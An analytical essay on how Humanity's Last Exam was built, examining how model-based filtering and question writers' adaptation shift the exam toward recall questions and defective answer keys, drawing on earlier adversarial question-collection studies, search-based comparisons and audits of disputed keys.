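Suppose the submitted questions fall into several types. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of submissions that belong to type *i*, and *f*ᵢ the chance that the models fail a question of that type, so that it survives. After filtering, the share of type *i* is

*p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ*f*ⱼ

The denominator sums over all the types and equals the overall pass rate. A type's share therefore grows if its questions survive more often than average and shrinks if they survive less often, regardless of their quality.

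In an invented example, contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 700 are reasoning-bound, 250 are recall-bound and 50 are defective. A defective question has a wrong answer key or wording so ambiguous that a good answer gets marked wrong. The right-hand columns show what happens to the same submissions if the models in the filter reason better but know no more facts.

| Type | Submitted | Survival rate | Kept | Share | Survival rate, better reasoners | Kept | Share |
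|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-bound | 700 | 10% | 70 | 37% | 2% | 14 | 10% |
| Recall-bound | 250 | 30% | 75 | 39% | 30% | 75 | 56% |
| Defective | 50 | 90% | 45 | 24% | 90% | 45 | 34% |
| All | 1,000 | 19% | 190 | 100% | 13% | 134 | 100% |

Reasoning-bound questions make up 70% of the submissions but only 37% of the questions the filter keeps, and that share falls to 10% when the filter uses better reasoners. So as models get better at reasoning, an exam built from their failures tests reasoning less, unless contributors respond by writing harder reasoning problems.

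The share of defective questions grows from 5% to 24%, and better models can't filter them out. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model is marked correct only if it makes the same mistake as the question's author. A model that works out the correct answer is marked wrong, so the question is kept.

The example's overall pass rate of 19% is close to HLE's 13,000 in 70,000 attempts, including retries, but that isn't evidence that the example is realistic. If every type of question passed 19% of the time, the overall rate would be the same and there would be no drift.

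HLE's real figures do limit the drift, though. Only 18.6% of attempts passed the filter, so even a type of question that always passed could increase its share at most about 5.4-fold. For recall-bound questions to make up half of what reached the reviewers, they must have been at least 9% of the attempts. That is a weak constraint, given that the rules invited some trivia. The limit is more worrying for defects. If only 3% of attempts were defective and nearly all of those passed, defects would make up around 15% of the questions that reached the reviewers, which is close to the expert disagreement rate that the builders measured after human review.

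Filtering with several models also magnifies small differences between question types. If the six models in HLE's text filter made their mistakes independently, and each missed 68% of one type and 82% of another, about 10% of the first type and 30% of the second would get past all six. A 14-point gap in each model's error rate would therefore be enough to produce the threefold gap in the example. Real models share many of their mistakes, which weakens this effect.

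### Which way did HLE's filter push?

The filter moves the exam away from whatever the current models do well, so whether it drifts towards trivia depends on what the models of late 2024 were good at. With the two survival rates in the example swapped, 30% of reasoning-bound questions survive and 10% of recall-bound ones, and the exam becomes 75% reasoning-bound, 9% recall-bound and 16% defective. The share of defective questions is more or less guaranteed to grow whichever way the exam drifts.

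Phan and colleagues break down their launch scores by subject, which allows a crude check. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, had not been part of the filter. It correctly answered 18.6% of the text-only questions in mathematics and 15.3% in physics, but only 5.2% in the humanities and 6.9% in the mixed "other" category. Adding it to the filter would have removed nearly a fifth of the mathematics questions and about a twentieth of the humanities ones.

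The shift is in the direction the critics would predict, but it is small. Mathematics would have gone from 41% of the exam to roughly 39%. Several rounds of filtering with better and better reasoners would produce a larger shift, and an organiser who built a new exam against today's models would see a much larger one. Subjects are also only a rough stand-in for types of question.

### What human review can undo

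Human review is a second filter, and it likewise multiplies each type's count by the chance that reviewers pass it. To restore the original mix exactly, reviewers would need to be strictest with the types that had survived the first filter most easily. In the first version of the example, they could keep all 70 reasoning-bound questions, 25 of the 75 recall-bound ones and 5 of the 45 defective ones. That would leave 100 questions in the original proportions, but reviewers would have to reject 50 sound recall-bound questions. They would also have to be able to tell the types apart and want to restore the original mix.

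HLE's reviewers had no such instruction, and their rubrics allowed trivia if it was challenging. A more realistic guess is that reviewers pass half of the sound questions, whatever their type, and a sixth of the defective ones. The exam would then be 44% reasoning-bound, 47% recall-bound and 9% defective. Review would have removed most of the defective questions without changing the ratio of recall to reasoning.

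Reviewers can spot vague wording or an open-ended question in a few minutes, but a wrong answer to a research-level algebra problem looks much like a right one. The defects that remain after a quick review are therefore mostly the ones that are hard to find. Reviewers also had to catch the filter's grading mistakes. Phan and colleagues reprint the instructions for reviewers to double-check that the model was wrong, because the automatic matching sometimes marked a correct answer as wrong, which meant a question could get through without stumping any model.

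Reviewers can't bring back the 630 reasoning-bound questions that the models answered correctly, some of which may have been the best in the pool. The 70 that remain aren't a random tenth of the original 700, because the filter also selects among questions of the same type. It keeps the problems that offer the most chances to make a mistake, which may be deep or just long and fiddly.

### What writers do when they can see the model's answer

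So far we have assumed that the share of each kind of question submitted stays fixed, but in practice contributors learn from how the models respond. HLE's contributors must have been able to see the responses, since they couldn't otherwise have followed the advice to revise questions that a model got right by faulty reasoning.

When a model correctly answers a question that depends on recall, the writer can easily make the question harder. The writer of the parish bell question, for example, can look for a smaller parish. But someone whose combinatorics problem o1 has just solved may need days to think of a harder one, and the prizes and co-authorship on offer make it tempting to switch to an obscure fact.

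Suppose that in the first version of the example everyone whose question the models answered submits one more question, and that half of those who had written reasoning-bound questions switch to recall-bound ones. The second round adds about 32 reasoning-bound questions, 147 recall-bound ones and 5 defective ones to the exam. Over both rounds, the exam is 27% reasoning-bound, 60% recall-bound and 13% defective. The pass rate moves only from 19% to 21%, so an organiser who watched only that number would not notice the switch to recall.

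One detail from Phan and colleagues fits this explanation. In their first audit, they treated an author's low acceptance rate as one sign that a question might be imprecise. Such an author may have kept adjusting questions until one was accepted, or may have been careless. The paper doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Earlier experiments with a model in the loop

Researchers studied this way of collecting questions several years before HLE, mostly for reading comprehension. In those tasks, the answer is a phrase in a short passage. The models were far weaker than those in HLE's filter, and the question writers were paid crowdworkers, not professors. But the experiments had comparison groups, which HLE's collection lacked.

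*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise against three models of increasing strength. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the model's answer overlapped enough with theirs, the model won and they had to try again. The models were BiDAF, from 2017; BERT, an early language model of the kind that underlies today's systems; and RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. The exercise produced 12,000 questions for each model. Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time, BERT 47% and RoBERTa 44%.

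In SQuAD, the standard set whose passages and procedure the experiment borrowed, the passage stated the answer almost word for word in 57% of a sample of 100 questions. That was true of only 8% of the questions that workers wrote against BiDAF. As the opposing model got stronger, more questions needed outside knowledge, and more required combining several pieces of information. The questions therefore required more recall and more reasoning, and less of the simple lookup that those models did well.

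The result counts against the idea that adversarial collection always leads to trivia. It also shows that the effect depends on which model the questions are written against. Questions that ask the reader to compare two things made up 11% of the set written against BiDAF but only 1% and 3% of the sets written against BERT and RoBERTa, probably because BiDAF was worse at comparisons.

Bartolo and colleagues also checked whether people could answer the questions, counting a question as answerable if at least one of three other workers gave a matching answer. That was true of 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, 85% against BERT and 83% against RoBERTa. The unanswerable share rose from 12% to 17% as the models improved, much as the formula predicts for defects. But the workers weren't experts, and some of the questions they missed were presumably sound but difficult. Telling those from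 defective questions is even harder for HLE, because very few people can answer its questions.

They also retrained each model on the same data from a different random starting point and tested it on the questions that the original had failed. The original BERT had got none of these exactly right, by design, but the retrained copies got almost 20%. So a fair number of the questions were not especially hard for BERT in general, and the original had failed them partly by chance. Something similar happened with HLE. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% even though it was one of the models used to filter the questions, and Phan and colleagues put such scores down to randomness in the models' answers. They kept the questions that models sometimes answered correctly, since removing them would have meant filtering even more aggressively.

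### Separating the writers from the filter

Bartolo and colleagues couldn't say how much of the change came from workers writing differently and how much from discarding the questions that the model answered. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran an experiment that can separate these effects. They randomly assigned workers to write questions against BERT, against a similar model called ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages and wrote five questions for each. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so fooling it with all five questions doubled a worker's pay.

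For each opponent model, the researchers then built three equal-sized sets of questions from the same passages. The first came from workers who wrote without a model. The second was a random sample of questions from workers who were trying to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained only questions that had fooled it. The table counts some of the question types in the smaller portion of each set that the researchers set aside for checking, which was 1,130 questions for BERT and 1,456 for ELECTRA.

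| Type of question and opponent | No model | Trying to fool the model | Fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When", BERT | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| "Who", BERT | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| "What", BERT | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Dates, ELECTRA | 223 | 157 | 86 |
| "What", ELECTRA | 542 | 619 | 641 |

The change from the first column to the second shows how the writers changed their habits, and the change from the second to the third shows what selection added. For "when" questions written against BERT, the writers' changes account for a drop of 45 and selection for another 53. For dates against ELECTRA, the figures are 66 and 71. For "what" questions against ELECTRA, most of the change came from the writers. The split is rough because passages with more questions that fooled the model contributed more to every set. Still, roughly half of the drift in content was present before anyone discarded a question.

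Unlike the drift, the extra difficulty came mostly from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. RoBERTa was not used to collect the three BERT sets, so its scores show how hard they were for a different model. After training only on older data, it gave exactly the right answer to 33% of the questions from workers with no model, 29% of those from workers trying to fool BERT, and 7% of those that did fool BERT. If HLE had dropped its filter but still paid people to beat models, the exam would probably have been much easier and would still have drifted.

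Kaushik and colleagues were mainly interested in training. BERT models trained on ordinary questions did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside tests than those trained on questions written to fool BERT. Among the models trained on adversarial questions, those trained on a random sample typically beat those trained only on questions that had fooled the model. The researchers concluded that trying to fool a model might matter more than succeeding. That helps someone choosing training data but is of little use to an exam builder, since a question can be poor training data and still be a good test.

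Their evidence on reasoning is mixed. In samples of 100 questions each, numerical reasoning was needed for 7 of the ordinary questions, 18 of those drawn at random from workers facing BERT, and 11 of those that fooled BERT. The corresponding numbers for ELECTRA were 10, 9 and 8. With samples that small, only the jump from 7 to 18 is much evidence of a real difference. It suggests that some writers turned to numerical reasoning when they noticed that BERT was bad at arithmetic.

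A few workers wrote trick questions instead. One asked for the number that was "one digit less than the largest number in the passage", which could mean one smaller or one digit shorter. The instructions forbade questions about the structure of the passage, and checkers rejected most of them, but some got into the final data.

Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers an existing question and asking them to edit it until the model fails. That would stop writers from changing the topic, though they could still make the wording worse.

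### Is such an exam fair to the models that built it?

If a question survives because of one model's quirks, the exam may be unfairly hard for that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used an algorithm to remove the examples that were easy for a chosen model from existing test sets, and repeated this with 18 different models. Filtering with stronger models lowered all models' scores more. In smaller experiments on two sets that people had written to defeat models, including Bartolo and colleagues' collection, all models' scores again fell, but the score of the model that the examples targeted fell disproportionately.

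HLE's launch results show little sign of this. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that came out a month later and wasn't used in the filter, scored 8.5%, a gap within the noise for an exam of this size. Using several models from three companies may have helped, because a question had to get past all of them. Bartolo and colleagues had recommended using a panel of models for the same reason. But a panel only removes the effect of individual models' quirks, not of the weaknesses they all share. It also doesn't filter out questions with wrong answer keys, because those mark a correct answer wrong whichever model gives it.

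### Counting only what able people can answer

A filter based only on models' answers can't separate hard questions from broken ones. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore that also uses people's answers. A question gets a high score only if skilled people usually answer it correctly and skilled models usually don't.

AdvScore builds on item response theory, which test designers use to estimate how hard a question is and how able each test-taker is from the same table of right and wrong answers. Each test-taker has a skill β. Each question has a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. The chance of a correct answer is

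σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A test-taker whose skill equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. When γ is near zero, everyone has about an even chance regardless of skill, so a correct answer is mostly luck.

To score a question, Sung and colleagues take the people who are above the human average and the models that are above the model average, and work out each group's average skill. The margin μ is the chance that the typical skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that the typical skilled model does. They divide the margin by 1 + δ, where δ measures how much the chances of success vary among the most expert people, as a penalty for ambiguity. Then they multiply by 1 + κ, a bonus for discriminability:

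AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

They compute κ from an integral over all skill levels. For this model, the integral equals γ when γ is positive, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).

Suppose a question has difficulty θ = 0 and γ = 1, and the typical skilled person has a skill of 1 and the typical skilled model −1. The person succeeds 73% of the time and the model 27%, a margin of 0.46. With δ = 0.05, the score is about 0.72. If the difficulty is 6 instead, as for a question that has a wrong answer key or asks for a fact that nobody on the panel knows, both chances of success fall below 1% and the score drops to almost zero. HLE's filter would pass this question as well as the first one.

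The ambiguity penalty has less effect than it seems to. If an ambiguous question gives everyone an even chance of answering correctly, the experts' chances don't vary, so δ is close to zero and there is almost no penalty. The question still adds little to the score, because the margin is close to zero too. Across the four datasets that Sung and colleagues tested, δ never averaged more than 0.11.

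They compared ten models with human answers on those datasets. One was TrickMe, which Eric Wallace and colleagues collected in 2019 by asking Quizbowl enthusiasts to write questions that would beat a question-answering system. Another was their own AdvQA, for which practised trivia writers wrote 399 questions while watching models respond. Editors and expert players checked these carefully and kept 182.

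AdvQA scored 0.31 and TrickMe 0.13. FM2, a set of fact-checking claims, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step general knowledge questions, scored −0.21, which means the models now did better than the people on both. When Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores for the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024, TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four at first, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle had been below zero since 2022.

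The results depend on who answers the questions. Bamboogle's human answers came from crowdworkers, and a panel of trivia champions might have given it a better score. This would be a serious problem for HLE, because clever generalists would fail nearly every question. The hummingbird question would score close to zero with them but quite well with bird anatomists. To use AdvScore on HLE, someone would need to find several specialists for each of its narrow fields, none of whom had written the questions they were answering.

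Even then, AdvScore would separate sound questions from defective ones without settling whether the sound ones are trivia. A question about a fact would score as highly as one that required a proof, if every specialist could answer both and no model could answer either. One of AdvQA's better-scoring questions asks which play you get by taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. The solver has to recognise the two as members of the Seven Sisters, a group of American women's colleges, subtract four and think of Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. People enjoy the question and models got it wrong, but it is hard to say whether it tests recall, tests reasoning or is a trick.

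### A matched set without the filter

To settle whether the filter caused HLE's drift, someone would need to compare its questions with a matched set that the same people wrote without the filter. Each contributor could write some questions while seeing the models' answers and others without access to a model, with a coin toss deciding which topics go in each set. Pay and review should be the same for both sets, and reviewers should judge the difficulty, so that contributors have no reason to put less effort into the questions they write without a model. The organisers would then test the models on every question and keep them all, including those the models answer correctly.

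Specialists who don't know where a question came from would label it as recall-bound, reasoning-bound or defective, ideally after testing whether supplying the missing facts makes it easy. If the recall-bound share is much higher among the questions that models failed than among all those written without a model on screen, selection caused the drift. If the share is also higher among all the questions written with a model on screen than among all those written without one, the writers were adapting to the model. If the share is about the same in every group, the trivia came from the rules that allowed it, or from what experts think of when asked for a hard question.

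A cheaper version could use the organisers' log of some 57,000 attempts that failed to stump the models. If the log includes the text of the questions, specialists could label 300 of those and 300 of the 13,000 that did stump the models, without knowing which group each question came from. The standard error on the difference in any type's share would be about 4 points, so a drift of 10 points would probably show up, but one of 3 points would not. The comparison would estimate the filter's effect directly, but not how writers adapted to it, because everyone in the log was trying to beat a model. The second sample should come from the 13,000 rather than the published 2,500, because the published set also reflects the reviewers' choices.

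## How much of the exam is recall and how much is reasoning

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, an early version of the exam's leaderboard page, describes the exam as a test of both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge. There is no agreed count of how many questions depend mainly on recall and how many mainly on reasoning. The available evidence is indirect, and it rules out extreme splits but leaves a wide range possible.

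### Subject labels

Mathematics makes up 41% of the whole exam. Researchers often use the text-only questions on their own, and *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,158 of these, of which 976 (45%) are mathematics. Physics, computer science and engineering bring the total to 68%. If a question's subject determined whether it tested recall or reasoning, about two-thirds of HLE would be reasoning.

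But the subject labels are loose, because Phan and colleagues let contributors choose or invent one for each question. The fifty most popular include chess, classical ballet and "puzzle". *The Answer Is Not the Argument* counts 182 questions labelled "physics", but 228 when it includes labels such as biophysics and quantum physics.

A question can also look like mathematics but depend mostly on knowing facts. Stanford's AIMS Lab publishes results for individual HLE questions, with the answer key and some of the models' responses but without the questions themselves. Judging from the responses, one question evidently takes six television actors, links any two who appeared in the same series between 2017 and 2022, and asks what kind of graph results. Classifying the graph is easy for anyone who knows a little graph theory, so nearly all the difficulty is in knowing who was in *Locke & Key*.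 Another question is about a Japanese incense game in which players sort five sticks by scent. There are 52 possible patterns, tradition matches each one to a chapter of *The Tale of Genji*, and the solver has to give the pattern for chapter 39. The answer is a partition of a five-element set, which looks like combinatorics, but a solver can find it in a table.

Humanities questions can also require reasoning. In the question about Hebrew syllables, a solver who has the pronunciation rules still has to apply them to every word of the verse.

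### What the launch scores suggest

Phan and colleagues broke down their launch results by category. The models they tested are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The table gives four models' scores on the text-only questions. The brackets show the approximate number of correct answers, calculated from the category sizes that Tang and colleagues list.

| Category | Questions | GPT-4o | Grok 2 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini (high) |
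|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 976 | 2.3% (22) | 3.2% (31) | 9.1% (89) | 18.6% (182) |
| Physics | 202 | 1.5% (3) | 4.5% (9) | 5.4% (11) | 15.3% (31) |
| Computer science and AI | 224 | 0.9% (2) | 3.6% (8) | 7.5% (17) | 8.4% (19) |
| Biology and medicine | 222 | 5.0% (11) | 5.4% (12) | 9.0% (20) | 10.0% (22) |
| Humanities and social science | 193 | 2.6% (5) | 1.0% (2) | 10.4% (20) | 5.2% (10) |
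| Other | 176 | 2.3% (4) | 1.1% (2) | 7.4% (13) | 6.9% (12) |
| Chemistry | 101 | 2.0% (2) | 1.0% (1) | 5.0% (5) | 9.0% (9) |
| Engineering | 64 | 1.6% (1) | 4.8% (3) | 14.5% (9) | 6.5% (4) |

OpenAI trained o3-mini, unlike GPT-4o, to work through a problem at length before answering. o3-mini answered about 239 more questions correctly than GPT-4o. Nearly four-fifths of that gain was in mathematics and physics, which make up 55% of the exam, while the gain in the humanities was only five questions.

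o3-mini's gains were uneven across subjects, which is roughly what we would expect if HLE mixes recall and reasoning. Extra reasoning helps with a problem that the solver can work out, but not with a fact it doesn't know, such as how many tendons a bird has. If HLE were almost entirely recall, o3-mini should have gained little in any subject, and if it were almost entirely reasoning and equally hard throughout, the gains should have been more even.

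DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned at length, but it did about as well in the humanities as in mathematics, so training a model to reason doesn't by itself produce the tilt toward mathematics. Model size is a likely explanation, since o3-mini was small, as its name suggests, and small models generally retain fewer facts, while R1 was very large. Compared with R1, o3-mini correctly answered twice as many mathematics questions but half as many humanities questions. That is hard to explain if the exam measures a single ability, so I give this contrast more weight than the rise from GPT-4o.

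Small numbers limit what either comparison can show. GPT-4o was one of the models used to filter the questions, so its scores were bound to start near zero. Grok 2, an xAI model that also did not reason at length, was not used in the filter. From Grok 2 to o3-mini, the mathematics score rose almost sixfold and the humanities score fivefold. The gains are therefore similar as ratios, though the gain in mathematics is still much larger in percentage points. But the humanities gain was from two correct answers to ten.

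A solver who guessed on HLE's multiple-choice questions and failed everything else could score nearly 5%. If multiple-choice questions are as common in the humanities as in the exam as a whole, o3-mini's 5.2% there may reflect hardly any knowledge. The gap of ten humanities questions between R1 and o3-mini is only about two standard errors, so it could just barely be chance. Their gap of 93 questions in mathematics is too large to be chance.

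The same breakdown for current models would be much more useful. If a model scored near 60%, the standard error on the 193 humanities questions would be about 3.5 points, and few of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. A 10-point gap between mathematics and the humanities would then be fairly clear.

### A hand count in physics

The most direct count covers only physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* kept 99 of 144 questions because they required several steps of reasoning. The 45 it rejected (31%) included questions of pure factual recall.

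The 31% figure may overstate how much of HLE's physics is trivia, because a question that takes one short calculation would also fail the test, and it isn't clear how many of the 45 were of that kind. A question can also pass the test without being reasoning-bound. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) quotes an HLE question that asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. Answering takes three steps, from Jason to his mother, to her father, and to his father, but each step only requires recalling a fact. Likewise, a physics problem can need a long derivation but be difficult only because the solver doesn't know one obscure constant.

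The count still allows a rough estimate for the whole exam. If 69% of questions in mathematics, computer science and engineering needed several steps of reasoning, matching the pass rate in physics, and none in the other subjects did, the share for all text-only questions would be 47%. If every mathematics question needed several steps, along with 69% in the other three technical subjects and half of everything else, the share would be 77%. These assumptions are guesses, and physics may be a poor guide to mathematics. But a figure far below half is hard to reach unless a lot of the mathematics is recall.

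Recent models do reasonably well on the physics questions that remained. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 of them, and 65% of their solutions reached the right answer. But the researchers had corrected the answer keys for 14 of these questions. If the models did equally well on those 14, and all their correct answers to them would have counted as wrong under the original keys, they would have scored about 53% with those keys. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 46% on the whole exam, so physics questions that need reasoning don't look dramatically easier or harder for current models than the rest.

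### What models gain from searching the web

Comparing models' scores with and without search should give some idea of how much of the exam is recall. A search engine can supply a missing fact but rarely the argument a particular question needs, so a model that fails a question on its own and answers it correctly after a search probably lacked a fact.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a pair of 2025 scores for Grok 4, 25.4% without web access and 38.6% with it. At face value, web access let the model answer more than a sixth of the questions it had otherwise failed. GPT-5's gain looks similar, from 25.3% on the full exam without tools to 35.2% in Tang and colleagues' list of models with tools, though the second figure covers only the text-only questions. Matching pairs for autumn 2026 models are hard to find.

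In a cleaner comparison, Wang and colleagues also gave 149 medical questions from HLE to Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer. It answered 23 correctly (15.4%) without search and 37 (24.8%) with it. One would expect medicine to involve a lot of recall, yet the agent still missed 112 questions when it could look things up. Some of those presumably needed reasoning. Others may have needed facts that the agent couldn't find, or had answer keys that no search would support.

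Such comparisons can reflect more than missing facts, partly because "tools" often means more than search. The system that Tang and colleagues built can run code as well as search, so it may answer a question by doing a long calculation correctly. It also makes several attempts, criticises them and chooses among them. With Gemini 3 Pro it scored 52.2%, while Tang and colleagues list 38.3% for the same model with ordinary tools. In a separate trial on 500 questions with a weaker model, the criticism stage raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer in five attempts from 39.4% to 43.2%. That stage used tools much less than the first round of attempts, so part of the gain probably came from reconsidering the problem.

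Another is that the answer itself may be online. HLE's questions are public, and an agent may come across a copy with the answer attached. Researchers call this search-time contamination. Wang and colleagues credit Han and colleagues with first describing it formally in 2025, by checking whether agents' searches led to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. But finding a page about the exam isn't the same as finding an answer, so Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of leakage:

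- the search results include a page connected with a benchmark, such as a dataset repository;
- a page the agent opens contains the question's wording or source, but not the answer;
- a page the agent opens contains both the question and the answer.

In the medical test, the search results linked to benchmark-related pages for 72 of the 149 questions, but the agent opened a page with the full answer for only three, all of which it got right. Had it got them wrong without those pages, its score would have been 22.8%, so these three leaks explain at most 2 of the 9 points it gained from search. The detector may have missed others, since it caught only 83% of the leaks people found in another medical dataset. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores on HLE's biology and chemistry questions by up to 4%. That could change a close ranking, but it doesn't explain most of the gain from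 search.

Removing easily searchable questions works in the opposite direction. Phan and colleagues used search-enabled models from OpenAI and Perplexity to find these questions, and report that leading models scored about the same before and after the removal. The recall questions that remain are therefore ones those tools couldn't easily answer, such as a question whose answer is deep in a monograph. Today's agents may find some of these answers, but a question that search doesn't help with could still be pure recall.

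A search can also turn up a theorem or worked example that supplies part of the reasoning, so the gain from search doesn't set a lower or upper limit on the share of the exam that is recall. It does show that models lose a fair number of marks because they lack facts, and that most of their failures remain when they can look things up.

### Newer scores and the results for single questions

Scores have risen quickly since launch. Live Science lists Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as the record holder on 12 February 2026, with 48.4%. In September 2026 the best text-only score was 61.4%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Published figures for the same model can differ by several points. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 40% or more, while Wikipedia's list has it at 34.4%. Differences in thinking time or available tools could explain the gap.

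Full-exam scores for the newest models are becoming scarcer as testers move to other benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, names nine benchmarks from OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, and HLE is not one of them. HLE's builders also maintain a revised version, HLE-Rolling. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, they have corrected it in response to feedback and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Those replacements select again for difficulty, so a count of recall and reasoning questions in the original exam may not hold for the revised one.

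A total score can't separate recall from reasoning, but results for individual questions might. If the two abilities are distinct, the same models should tend to miss questions of the same type, as the contrast between o3-mini and R1 suggests. A statistician could look for such groups of questions using the results alone, and specialists could then read a few questions from each group to see what they have in common.

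The data from Stanford's AIMS Lab are a start, but they are too patchy to show how much of the exam is recall and how much is reasoning. They cover 19 systems and 1,792 questions, with results for only 39% of the possible system-question pairs, or about seven systems per question on average. Two of the systems score exactly zero, which looks more like a fault in the data than a real result. Some responses cite Wikipedia or the film database IMDb, so some systems could evidently search, while others may have relied on memory. The questions also aren't labeled by type.

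Artificial Analysis has gone further and sorted questions by type. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its overall index now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions that models answer without tools. It lists the original HLE among its legacy tests. The even split looks deliberate, so it doesn't show that half the exam is recall. But if all 1,000 questions come from the public set, at least a fifth of HLE's questions are knowledge questions and at least a fifth are reasoning questions, by Artificial Analysis' standard. That would be enough to reject both the claim that HLE is only trivia and the claim that trivia is a negligible part of it.

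Anyone sorting questions by hand has to decide how to label those that need both recall and reasoning. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018) had annotators label the two separately for a set of school science questions. To label knowledge, they imagined having an ideal source of it and asked which types a person would need from that source. They could choose several labels, in order of importance. The paper also points out that the kind of reasoning a solver has to use depends on the knowledge available. A label therefore can't fully describe the reasoning unless it also specifies what the solver already knows. For example, someone who remembers a formula only has to substitute numbers, while someone who has forgotten it has to derive it.

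### Supplying the missing facts

A better way to separate recall from reasoning is to give a model the facts a question needs and see whether it can then answer. Letting the model search is a crude version of this experiment, because the model may never find the right fact or may find the whole answer.

Researchers could start with a random sample of 300 questions covering every subject, limiting how many come from any one contributor because a few people wrote a lot of the exam. SciTechDaily reports that Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, contributed 73 of the 2,500 public questions, the second-highest total. One writer's questions probably resemble each other, so a sample with many of them would be less informative than a more varied sample of the same size.

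For each question, a specialist would read the contributor's solution and list the facts it uses. It is hard to keep reasoning out of such a list, but a workable rule is to count something as a fact only if it could appear in a reference work written without the question in mind. The total of five tendons counts because Zusi's monograph gives it. For the question about two tokens on a graph, the list could include the general theorem about when a random process settles into a uniform distribution, but not the observation that the tokens can swap places by going round a loop of odd length, since that is part of solving the problem. A second specialist, who hadn't seen the first one's reasons, would check each list for reasoning included by mistake.

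Each model would then answer every question several times under three conditions: with no help, with the needed facts, and with the same number of true but useless facts from the same field. The useless facts are a control, because models answer inconsistently and will get some questions right that they failed before, whatever the researchers add to the prompt. The researchers should also mix the needed facts with irrelevant ones, because a short list of exactly the right theorems suggests how to solve the problem.

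Suppose a model fails 150 of the 300 questions without help. It answers 15 of those when given useless facts and 75 when given the needed facts. The difference is 60 questions, so about 40% of the failures were recall-bound for that model. Most of the 75 questions it still fails would be reasoning-bound.

The result would apply only to the model tested. Given the facts, a stronger reasoner might solve a problem that a weaker one still couldn't, so the share of failures due to missing facts could rise as models improve. The experiment couldn't classify questions that the model already answers without help, though researchers could test those on an older model that fails them. Running the experiment on a series of models would show whether the newer ones have improved mainly by knowing more or by reasoning better.

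The specialists would have to check the answer keys first. Supplying facts can't help a model match a wrong answer key, so every question with a faulty key would appear to test reasoning rather than recall. So would a question that depends on an unstated convention, unless the specialist noticed the convention and listed it among the facts. Without that check, the experiment would make HLE look like a better test of reasoning than it is.

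## When the answer depends on a convention or a disputed key

A good solver can lose a mark on HLE because the answer key is wrong, because it is one of several answers a specialist could defend, or because it depends on something only the question's author has seen. Audits of the exam tend to count these faults together, although they need different fixes.

### False keys

One pharmacy question asks for the "beyond-use date" of a single-dose ampoule, meaning how long staff may use the contents after opening it in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour, and the author's solution cites the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing medicines. FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions, including this one. It read the cited chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit covers vials but not ampoules, whose contents staff must use immediately. An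 independent expert agreed. The distinction makes sense because a vial has a rubber stopper that closes after a needle goes through it, while an ampoule is a sealed glass tube that stays open once someone snaps off the neck. The question's author had considered "immediately" and rejected it as merely best practice, so the error is a misreading of a rule that anyone can look up.

FutureHouse's best-known example, about snakeflies, is harder to judge. The question asks what adult snakeflies "have been recorded feeding on". The options are nectar, fungus, three items named after New Zealand plants (a pollen, a leaf tissue and a kind of aphid), and two combinations of these. The key is nectar. The question's author writes in the solution that several papers record nectar feeding, and rules out the New Zealand items because nobody has ever found a snakefly there.

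FutureHouse could not find any such paper. A study of stomach contents in snakeflies and their relatives found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. A review of the group reported nectar feeding only in other insects. The author's claim about New Zealand is also doubtful. According to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies there about a century ago, but they never became established.

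None of this proves the key false, because a search can miss a record, and one good record of a snakefly drinking nectar would confirm the key. The builders' general defence is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. Nectar is probably the most plausible one left after ruling out New Zealand, but this question asks what people have recorded, so plausibility is the wrong standard. The key is unsupported, which is a good reason to remove the question but not to count the key as a proven error.

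Mathematics offers clearer cases, in which the key is wrong under any convention or school of thought. *HLE-Verified* describes a question about the dimension of a certain space of differential forms on *n*-dimensional projective space. The standard argument subtracts (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 from (*n* + 1)², which leaves *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The original key gave a different formula, which failed when the checkers worked out the answer for small values of *n*.

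### Several defensible answers

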